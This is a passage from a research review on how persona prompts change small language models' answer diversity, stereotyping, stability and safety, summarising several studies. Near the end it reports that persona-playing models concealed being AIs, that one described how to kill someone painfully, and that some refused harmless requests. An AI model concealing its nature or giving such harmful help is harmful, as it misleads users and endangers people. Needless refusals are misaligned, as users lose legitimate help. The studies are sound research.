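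Some of the clumping may come from the personas. Each one set five traits at one of three levels, which allows only 243 combinations, so a model that follows the labels closely will produce groups of similar answers. The researchers also combined attributes without regard to how common the combinations are, and deliberately kept unusual ones, so even a perfect simulation of these personas might not resemble a sample of Americans.

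The models also exaggerated the assigned traits, Llama-3.1-8B much more than Qwen3-4B. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between high and low personas with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The gap was 7.8 in Llama and 4.2 in Qwen, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for typical differences between human groups. That comparison is a bit unfair, because groups such as men and women aren't defined by the trait being measured. If a trait follows a bell curve and "high" and "low" mean the top and bottom thirds, *d* is already about 4.1. By that standard, Llama exaggerated a lot and Qwen hardly at all.

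### The same model can collapse on one task and not another

Further training on characters made a Llama model's personality answers less varied and its moral answers more varied. The resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, had the least varied answers of all eight models on the personality questionnaire, where 83.7% of its ratings were 3, the neutral option, and the rest were all 1 or 5. It had the most varied answers on the moral dilemmas, where it used the equivalent of 4.27 of the five options, compared with 2.99 for the original Llama model.

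The wide spread of moral answers may not reflect the characters, though. A model that rated every dilemma at random would use nearly all five options, and its answers would look highly complex because random errors on 131 questions are independent. In CoSER-Llama-8B, a persona's politics explained only 0.3% of the variation in moral ratings. Xiao and colleagues describe repeated samples only for the self-introductions, so readers can't tell how much the moral answers would vary between samples of the same persona.

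Qwen3-4B had the opposite problem, with answers that varied little between personas. It scored 1.20 effective answers on the moral dilemmas, which is the score a question would get if about 91% of personas chose one option and 9% chose another. On 17 of the 131 dilemmas, every persona gave the same rating. This looks like severe collapse, but there were no human answers for comparison, and real people might agree about many of the dilemmas too. The prompt also told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which is an odd instruction for testing how much a persona's own outlook matters.

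The system message also differed between tasks. For the questionnaire, it described the model as a helpful assistant acting out a persona. For the introductions, it told the model to stay fully in character, which is closer to a strong persona prompt. These instructions could partly explain differences in results between the tasks.

To find shared openings in the introductions, the researchers took the first sentence of 500 texts per model and replaced names and numbers with blanks. In Qwen3-4B, 13.6% of the texts then had the same first sentence, compared with 20.5% in CoSER-Llama-8B and 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B.

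Llama's introductions were formulaic in a way this measure doesn't capture. According to Xiao and colleagues, the introductions followed a fixed sequence of 11 parts, from a greeting, name and age through work, hardships and hobbies to moral principles and a closing summary. Their example is Pierre, a 62-year-old electrician in France, who begins with "Bonjour" and describes his health, gardening and politics before admitting that he is a bit rough around the edges. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B instead gave an electrician of nearly the same age a life story that included a late husband and an old arrest.

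Some of this order probably comes from the prompt, which asked for the persona's background, values and view of the world in roughly that sequence. People given the same request might also start with their names. Without human introductions for comparison, we can't tell how much repetition is too much.

The introductions also left out much of what the prompts specified. Averaged over the eight models, 86% mentioned the persona's country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The figure for gender, 89%, may be too high because the researchers searched for "he" followed by a space. If the search also matched those letters inside longer words, every "the" would have counted as a mention of a man.

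Because each persona wrote three introductions, the researchers could separate persona variety from sample variety. They calculated an intraclass correlation for features such as word count, hedging and emotional words:

consistency = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*)

*B* measures the variation between personas, *W* measures the variation between samples from the same persona, and *k* is the number of samples. With three samples and *B* four times as large as *W*, the score is (4 − 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, close to Qwen3-4B's 0.51. About half the variation in Qwen3-4B's style came from the personas, even though many of the texts shared an opening. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was only a third, so two introductions by the same persona could differ nearly as much as introductions by different personas.

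### Thinking makes little difference

If a persona makes a model reason less, the loss of reasoning might also make its answers more uniform. The nearest test used Qwen3-32B, well above the size of a small model, with its thinking switched on and off:

| Measure | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Personality: coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Personality: *H* | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Personality: complexity | 5.1 | 6.0 |
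| Personality: effective answers | 3.23 | 3.32 |
| Moral dilemmas: complexity | 31.7 | 34.9 |
| Moral dilemmas: effective answers | 1.83 | 2.01 |

Without thinking, the answers were slightly more varied on every measure except coverage, which stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from the model's weights, not its reasoning. At least in this model, thinking neither caused the uniformity nor fixed it. The comparison didn't include the self-introductions, where planning might matter more.

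### What variety would the model have without a persona?

*The Chameleon's Limit* has no condition without a persona. Its only baseline is a set of human responses to the questionnaire. It therefore shows that personas fail to produce human-like variety, but not that they remove variety the model already had.

Personas may well have added variety to the answers. If Qwen3-4B, with no persona, rated a personality statement 1,144 times and chose one option 95% of the time and a second option the other 5%, it would have 1.1 effective answers. The 2.98 it reached with personas would be a large increase, although still below the human figure of 3.69.

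The default assistant can already be formulaic. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that one short template matched 92.1% of a small Llama 3.1 model's empathic responses and covered 58.3% of the text in the responses it matched. A persona with its own template might replace one formula with another.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without personas. With personas, models predicted survey answers better on questions that divided people than on questions where most people agreed. Without personas, the pattern reversed. This suggests that persona attributes add some of the disagreement that the models' default answers lack.

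How much persona attributes affect a model's answers can depend on the prompt's wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how attributes such as risk tolerance shifted the answers of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested six of the models with changed wording. In all six, they predicted the shifts better by learning the pattern again than by reusing the one learned from the earlier wording. *The Chameleon's Limit* used one template for its persona descriptions, so different attributes might matter with another wording.

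### More varied words, more repeated phrases

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares answers from two small Llama models with and without personas. The study used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas, such as a PR manager who knows how to write press releases for influencers. Each persona also had a shorter version with only the first part of the description ("a PR manager").

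One of their measures is the compression ratio, the size of the text divided by its compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more variety. The researchers also compressed the sequence of word classes (noun, verb and so on) to find repeated sentence patterns. Self-repetition measures how often long phrases recur in different answers, and a lower score again means more variety.

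| Model | Persona | Compression ratio | Compression ratio, word classes | Self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 2.74 | 5.70 | 1.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Detailed | 2.62 | 5.34 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.77 | 5.78 | 1.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detailed | 2.63 | 5.36 | 2.04 |

Both models used more varied words and sentence patterns with personas, but they repeated long phrases more. Self-repetition rose by 20% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. It also rose when the prompt set a word limit, so longer answers probably don't explain it. Stock phrases such as "As a PR manager, I" are a likelier cause. A score for similarity of meaning hardly changed, and detailed personas did no better than short ones.

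Kambhatla and colleagues found that personas reduced the compression ratio more in the two small models than in Llama-3.3-70B, where it fell from 2.77 to 2.71. A lower ratio indicates more diverse text, so these figures don't quite support their conclusion that personas increase diversity only in larger models.

Answers can differ in wording but share the same idea. When asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama-3.3-70B recommended Palm Springs, which is several hundred miles away. With a PR manager persona, it recommended Palm Springs again in more enthusiastic language, and with the detailed persona it added that influencers love the architecture.

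This study comes closer than *The Chameleon's Limit* to the complaint about formulaic answers, because it compares answers to different questions. But each answer it compares also comes from a different persona, so the scores combine variety across questions with variety across personas. A hundred characters answering one question each could easily use more varied words than one character answering all hundred. Every persona answered every prompt, so the researchers could regroup the answers by persona and measure variety across questions directly.

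Kambhatla and colleagues also found that personas made answers more alike in length, but they show this only for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters. Its answers varied most in length without a persona and least with a detailed one.

### Is the default assistant the most predictable character?

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token:

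entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. If the model gives two words a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 95% and the other 5%, the entropy is 0.20.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B write under eight different personas, then measured its entropy as it read those texts under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lowest when the model wrote and read as the default assistant. It was slightly higher when the model wrote and read as another persona, and higher still when the writing and reading personas differed.

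This is mild evidence against the idea that personas make a model more predictable. Higher entropy should make repeated samples differ more, but the differences may be trivial. A model playing a pirate may assign similar probabilities to "matey" and "ye scurvy dog" and give the same advice after either. The result may also not apply to small models. The persona comparison used a single large model, and a related effect, in which models have lower entropy on their own text than on other models' text, was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew with size.

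The same paper contains a better test of variety, though without personas. G. and Lindsey gave the model open requests such as "Think of a food" 50 times each and counted the topics it chose. For all eight requests, the chat-trained model settled on the same topic more often than the version without chat training. Repeating the test with a pirate persona would show whether the model names a wider or narrower range of foods as a pirate than as the assistant.

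### Choosing personas for variety

Someone who wants varied answers can choose personas that differ from one another. Moon, Cho and colleagues did this in *Breaking Homogeneity* (September 2026) with Gemma-4-31B, which is not a small model. They used an embedding model to map persona descriptions by meaning. One method selected descriptions that were far apart on this map, and another had a language model repeatedly rewrite descriptions to move them into sparsely populated regions.

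They then generated 50 responses to each of a set of open-ended questions. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different responses, taking similarity of meaning into account:

| Condition | Average similarity | Effective responses |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.946 | 1.39 |
| Random personas | 0.864 | 2.17 |
| Personas evolved to differ | 0.798 | 2.81 |

Even randomly chosen personas increased variety, and the evolved ones doubled it compared with no persona. Nearly all the responses were still valid answers.

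Without personas, the average distance between responses was 1 − 0.946 = 0.054. With random personas, it was 0.136, and responses from different personas were 0.068 further apart than responses from the same one. The overall average can't exceed the average distance between different personas, so responses from the same persona must have been at least 0.136 − 0.068 = 0.068 apart on average. If the distances with and without personas were measured the same way, repeated samples under one persona didn't collapse into similar answers, but varied slightly more on average than samples with no persona.

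The benefit depends on the task. When the model had to list ten nouns as unrelated as possible, random personas changed its score only from 89.13 to 89.15. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, a prompt that encouraged creativity increased variety more than personas did. The evolved personas raised a diversity score from 1.42 to 2.53, the creativity prompt raised it to about 5.2, and the two together raised it to 6.11. The creativity prompt made the suggested uses less useful, but adding the personas caused little or no further loss. The usefulness rating was 4.30 for the plain request and 3.38 with both.

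### Stereotyped wording

Personas can also make answers formulaic in ways that depend on the persona's demographic group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* examined self-descriptions by personas of different races and genders, using five models that included Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. It counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's descriptions than in those of a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). Black personas often mentioned resilience and strength, Hispanic women personas described themselves as vibrant and proud, and nonbinary personas talked a lot about identity. Nonbinary personas' descriptions also tended to vary least in content.

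All five models used fewer marked words when the prompt implied the group through a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", than when it stated the group outright. An interview format, in which the persona has already answered a question about race or gender, had a similar effect. In the two small models, both changes also tended to make the descriptions' content more varied.

The prompt format could change the language of the answer. When OLMo-2-7B received a direct instruction such as "You are a Hispanic woman", 31.0% of its descriptions for Hispanic personas weren't in English, although the prompts were. With the interview format, all its descriptions were in English. Llama-3.1-8B's non-English share instead rose from 8.3% with direct instructions to 12.6% with the interview format, and the model wrote only in English when the prompt used names.

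Fewer stereotypes may simply mean a weaker persona. Surnames are ambiguous clues, and the models took some that are common among Black Americans to belong to people in France. A weaker persona is a less convincing explanation for the interview format. In OLMo-2-7B, this format also brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups when the prompt named the group explicitly, reducing the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12. A model that merely ignored the persona would be unlikely to match the group better.

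## How model size, model family and conversation length change the effects

Small models might react strongly to personas because they are small, or because of how their developers trained them. Comparing models from different families can't separate these explanations. In the persona stability tests from *PerMix-RLVR*, stability rose steeply with size within the Llama family. But Qwen3-4B was slightly more stable than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so comparing only those two would hide this trend.

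Comparisons within a model family are fairer but imperfect, because developers often train the small models differently from the large ones, as with the distilled Qwen3 models. Training can also differ a lot between versions of similar size. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, for example, Llama-3.1-8B made far fewer false refusals than Llama-2-7B.

### Three sizes from each family

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested three sizes from each of three families. The table shows the percentage of their 27 tasks on which the worst of several irrelevant details significantly lowered accuracy:

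| Family and sizes | Detail | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Name | 14 | 33 | 48 |
| | Favourite colour | 25 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | Name | 22 | 59 | 40 |
| | Favourite colour | 40 | 51 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 72B) | Name | 51 | 25 | 40 |
| | Favourite colour | 14 | 33 | 25 |

The smallest model was the least affected in five of the six rows. In a regression across all nine models, size had no significant effect on robustness to these details. This doesn't quite show that small models are as robust as large ones, because they often start with lower accuracy, and a model that solves 20% of a set of problems can lose at most 20 points.

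Model size affected whether the remedies worked. The remedies were telling the model that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect the quality of its answer, having it revise a normal answer in character, and doing both. Across all nine models, the remedies failed to improve robustness and weakened the benefit of expert personas, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B they improved robustness and preserved the benefit. Two models are too few to show at what size the remedies start to work, but adding a sentence to the prompt probably won't fix the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model.

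Other comparisons within model families don't show a consistent effect of size either. Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters gave unsafe responses at similar rates when prompted with personas. In the questionnaires used by Schwager and colleagues, the persona explained more of the variation in answers as models approached 14 billion parameters, so the larger models were, if anything, more responsive to their assigned personas.

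### How stable the answers are

Larger models give steadier answers when only the order of the questions changes. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models of 1 to 685 billion parameters, with the questions in 250 random orders. The standard deviation of each model's answers to the same question fell significantly with model size, but was still above 0.3 on the five-point scale in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

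Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, which may be too strong. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. They acknowledge that some of the improvement with size may be a ceiling effect, because larger models gave more extreme answers, which have less room to vary.

The effect of personas on stability depended on the character. A Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the default assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia gave less steady ones. The second result may just reflect how the model portrays people with schizophrenia.

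Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more when models reasoned first than when they answered directly. They tested several model families, including Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In gpt-oss, variation rose with each increase in reasoning effort. The researchers suggest that the models write different justifications on different runs and so reach different conclusions.

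Reasoning may make ratings vary more because the models in this experiment sampled their words partly at random. A reasoning trace involves hundreds of random choices, while a rating given without reasoning involves only one. This would also explain why most of the models put more probability on each rating they gave, even as their ratings varied more. Once the trace supports a 4, the model is almost sure to write 4.

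If reasoning adds variation, a persona that shortened a small model's reasoning could make repeated answers to one question more uniform. This experiment didn't test that because it covered only the assistant persona. The earlier finding that thinking slightly reduced variety in Qwen3-32B mostly concerned differences between personas, so the two results don't conflict.

### Variation between personas and within one

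Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of variation. They gave 15 models 100 personas and 30 questions about morality, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Every model answered every question ten times as each persona. Two scores summarise the results:

robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers from the same persona)

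susceptibility = average over questions of the standard deviation between the personas' mean answers

Suppose one persona always answers 2 and another always answers 4. The standard deviation of their means is 1, so susceptibility is 1. Neither persona's answers vary, so robustness is infinite.

Robustness ranged from 3.3 in DeepSeek V3 to 108 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and model family accounted for 96% of the variation in its logarithm. These values correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.01 for Claude, so both models were fairly consistent, partly because the experimenters set the sampling temperature close to zero. Even in DeepSeek V3, answers varied more than twice as much between personas as they did when the same persona answered repeatedly.

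Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. Many developers don't publish parameter counts, so Costa and colleagues ranked the models by size within each series. Larger versions tended to be slightly more susceptible. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.79 and GPT-4o Mini 0.66, although Grok 4 scored lower than the smaller Grok 4 Fast. The overall trend could be due to chance (p = 0.15). None of the 15 models is known to be small, so the trend may not extend below 10 billion parameters.

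Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly determines robustness and pre-training mainly determines susceptibility. The evidence for this is thin, because models in a family usually share both pre-training data and post-training methods, so a family difference could come from either. They also conclude that susceptibility doesn't depend on family, but family accounted for 54% of its variation. With 15 models in six families, random grouping would account for 36% on average. The difference between 54% and 36% isn't statistically significant, but with so few models the study could easily have missed a real effect.

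### Which model matters more than how large it is

Models also vary widely in how often they say they are AIs while playing a human expert. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* reports a test of 16 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The prompts cast them as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner, then asked where their expertise came from. The models disclosed that they were AIs 99.9% of the time without a professional persona, but between 2.8% and 73.6% of the time with one, depending on the model.

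Model size predicted disclosure rates poorly. Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, disclosed 61.4% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B did so only 4.1% of the time. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 33 percentage points among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and more than 50 points in each larger size group.

Parameter count alone explained almost none of the variation in the results. It improved the fit of a statistical model by 0.018, while the identity of the language model improved it by 0.359. Identity could hardly have improved the fit less than parameter count did, because each language model has only one size, so knowing which model it is also means knowing its size.

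Training made a large difference between models of the same size. The standard version of Qwen3-235B disclosed 72.5% of the time, and the version trained to reason first disclosed 24.1%. The study suggests that reasoning makes some models better at following the instruction to be the expert. If so, more reasoning could strengthen a persona instead of restoring the default assistant. But gpt-oss-20b also reasons before answering and disclosed 70.5% of the time, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

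The wording of the prompt also affected the disclosure rate, which averaged 23.7% under the neurosurgeon persona. Adding "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 13.7%, while telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised it to 65.8%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 28.3%. Much of the concealment therefore seems to come from how the models interpret the persona prompt rather than from an inability to step outside the role.

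### The same size with different training

Zhou and colleagues used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so size can't explain much of the difference between the models. They measured how changing one attribute of a persona shifted a model's preference between two answers, before and after post-training. They expressed the preference as log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If making a persona more tolerant of risk raises the log odds of a risky choice by 0.5 before post-training and by 1.0 after it, post-training has doubled the effect, so the gain is 2.

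After training, persona effects were on average between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as before, depending on the model. Training also changed the effects of some attributes more than others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most persona effects but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements).

These patterns carried over to new questions to a limited extent. The researchers estimated gains for each attribute and kind of question from 181 questions, then predicted the effects on 45 new ones. In six of seven models, separate gains predicted these effects better than a single multiplier for all attributes, but the improvement was small and passed the strictest statistical test only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

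The patterns carried over poorly from one model to another. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 ways of predicting one model's effects from another's gains, adjusting only the overall strength. These predictions were worse than those from a single multiplier in 40 cases, significantly so in 29. Even though Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1 start from the same base model, Llama-3.1's gains didn't predict Tülu-3's effects significantly better than a single multiplier did. Tülu-3's own gains could predict the pattern in those effects.

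This is good evidence that a persona result from one 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for another. But the evidence comes from forced choices between two answers, and may not apply to refusals or written reasoning. Long persona descriptions may also have different effects from short ones. In the models before post-training, adding a trait to a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect of the trait alone.

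### Conversations of more than 100 rounds

Most persona experiments test a model on a single question, right after the persona prompt. *Persistent Personas?* tested personas over more than 100 rounds of conversation. Three of its seven models were small: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Nemotron 8B. The others were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B, Nemotron 49B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Under a strong persona prompt, the models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life. Others consisted of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon.

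The researchers generated each conversation in advance, cut it at ten points from beginning to end, and asked the test questions after each cut, because running a new conversation for every question would have been very expensive. They did the same without a persona, which separates the fading of the persona from other effects of a long conversation.

A judge model rated how well the responses matched the character's knowledge and style and whether they stayed in character. Other tests covered the character's personality, the quality of answers to general instructions, obedience to precise constraints on the response, and refusal. The table summarises the main results for models with personas:

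| Measure | At the start | During interviews | During ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | High | Falls significantly only near the end | Falls from about round 7 |
| Quality on general instructions | Below the no-persona baseline | Rises to the baseline | Rises, then falls |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Below the baseline | Rises towards the baseline | Rises towards the baseline |
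| Refusal of harmless requests | Above the baseline | Rises | Falls |

As the conversations went on, the characters became more like the default assistant. Their measured personalities moved closer to the baseline's, and they used fewer phrases typical of their character and more typical of the assistant. By the end, an algorithm that looks for wording specific to one set of texts found 41% fewer patterns separating responses with and without personas. The persona prompt was still in context, since the conversations fitted within every model's limit. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the prompt's influence.

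Models began refusing harmful requests again as they drifted out of character. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, described where to strike when asked how to kill someone painfully. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused outright. This fits the view that a persona weakens refusal by displacing the default assistant, but the researchers didn't separately vary how closely the models stayed in character, so something else could have caused both changes.

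The baseline refused fewer harmless requests, so a simple return to it wouldn't explain why false refusals rose during interviews. Some of these refusals are in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, objected that she wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". Others sound like those of an overcautious assistant. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, at first helped stage a massacre for a television programme but refused the same request after 102 rounds.

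The refusal results are more trustworthy than those for general instructions, because the judge almost always agreed with a human rater about refusals (κ = 0.96) but agreed little better than chance about the quality of general answers (κ = 0.12). A program, rather than a judge, scored the test of precise constraints. Models with personas generally did worse than the baseline on that test, and their scores mostly didn't change significantly over the conversation.

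### Small models in long conversations

*Persistent Personas?* also provides the most direct evidence that strong personas weaken refusal more in small models. The researchers sorted the models into three size levels: the smaller model in each open family, the larger one, and Gemini. Models with personas refused fewer harmful requests than the baseline, but this gap shrank by about 5 percentage points with each step up in size. Larger models stayed in character better over the conversation, and their refusal rates changed less.

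These estimates are less certain than they look. The regression treats the results for the eight characters as independent evidence, but they all come from the same seven models. Gemini's size is undisclosed, and Qwen3 30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it may not be effectively larger than Qwen3 4B.

Some of the missing refusals were also harmless. When asked how to "snipe" a local politician, Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, interpreted the word as exposing how out of touch the politician was with ordinary people.

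Conversation history can also make small models less consistent. Tosato and colleagues asked models reworded personality questions, with and without the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. Including this history made answers much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. This may be because small models copy their earlier answers too readily, so a change caused by the wording of one question spreads to the next. The history came only from the same questionnaire, so ordinary conversation might have a different effect.
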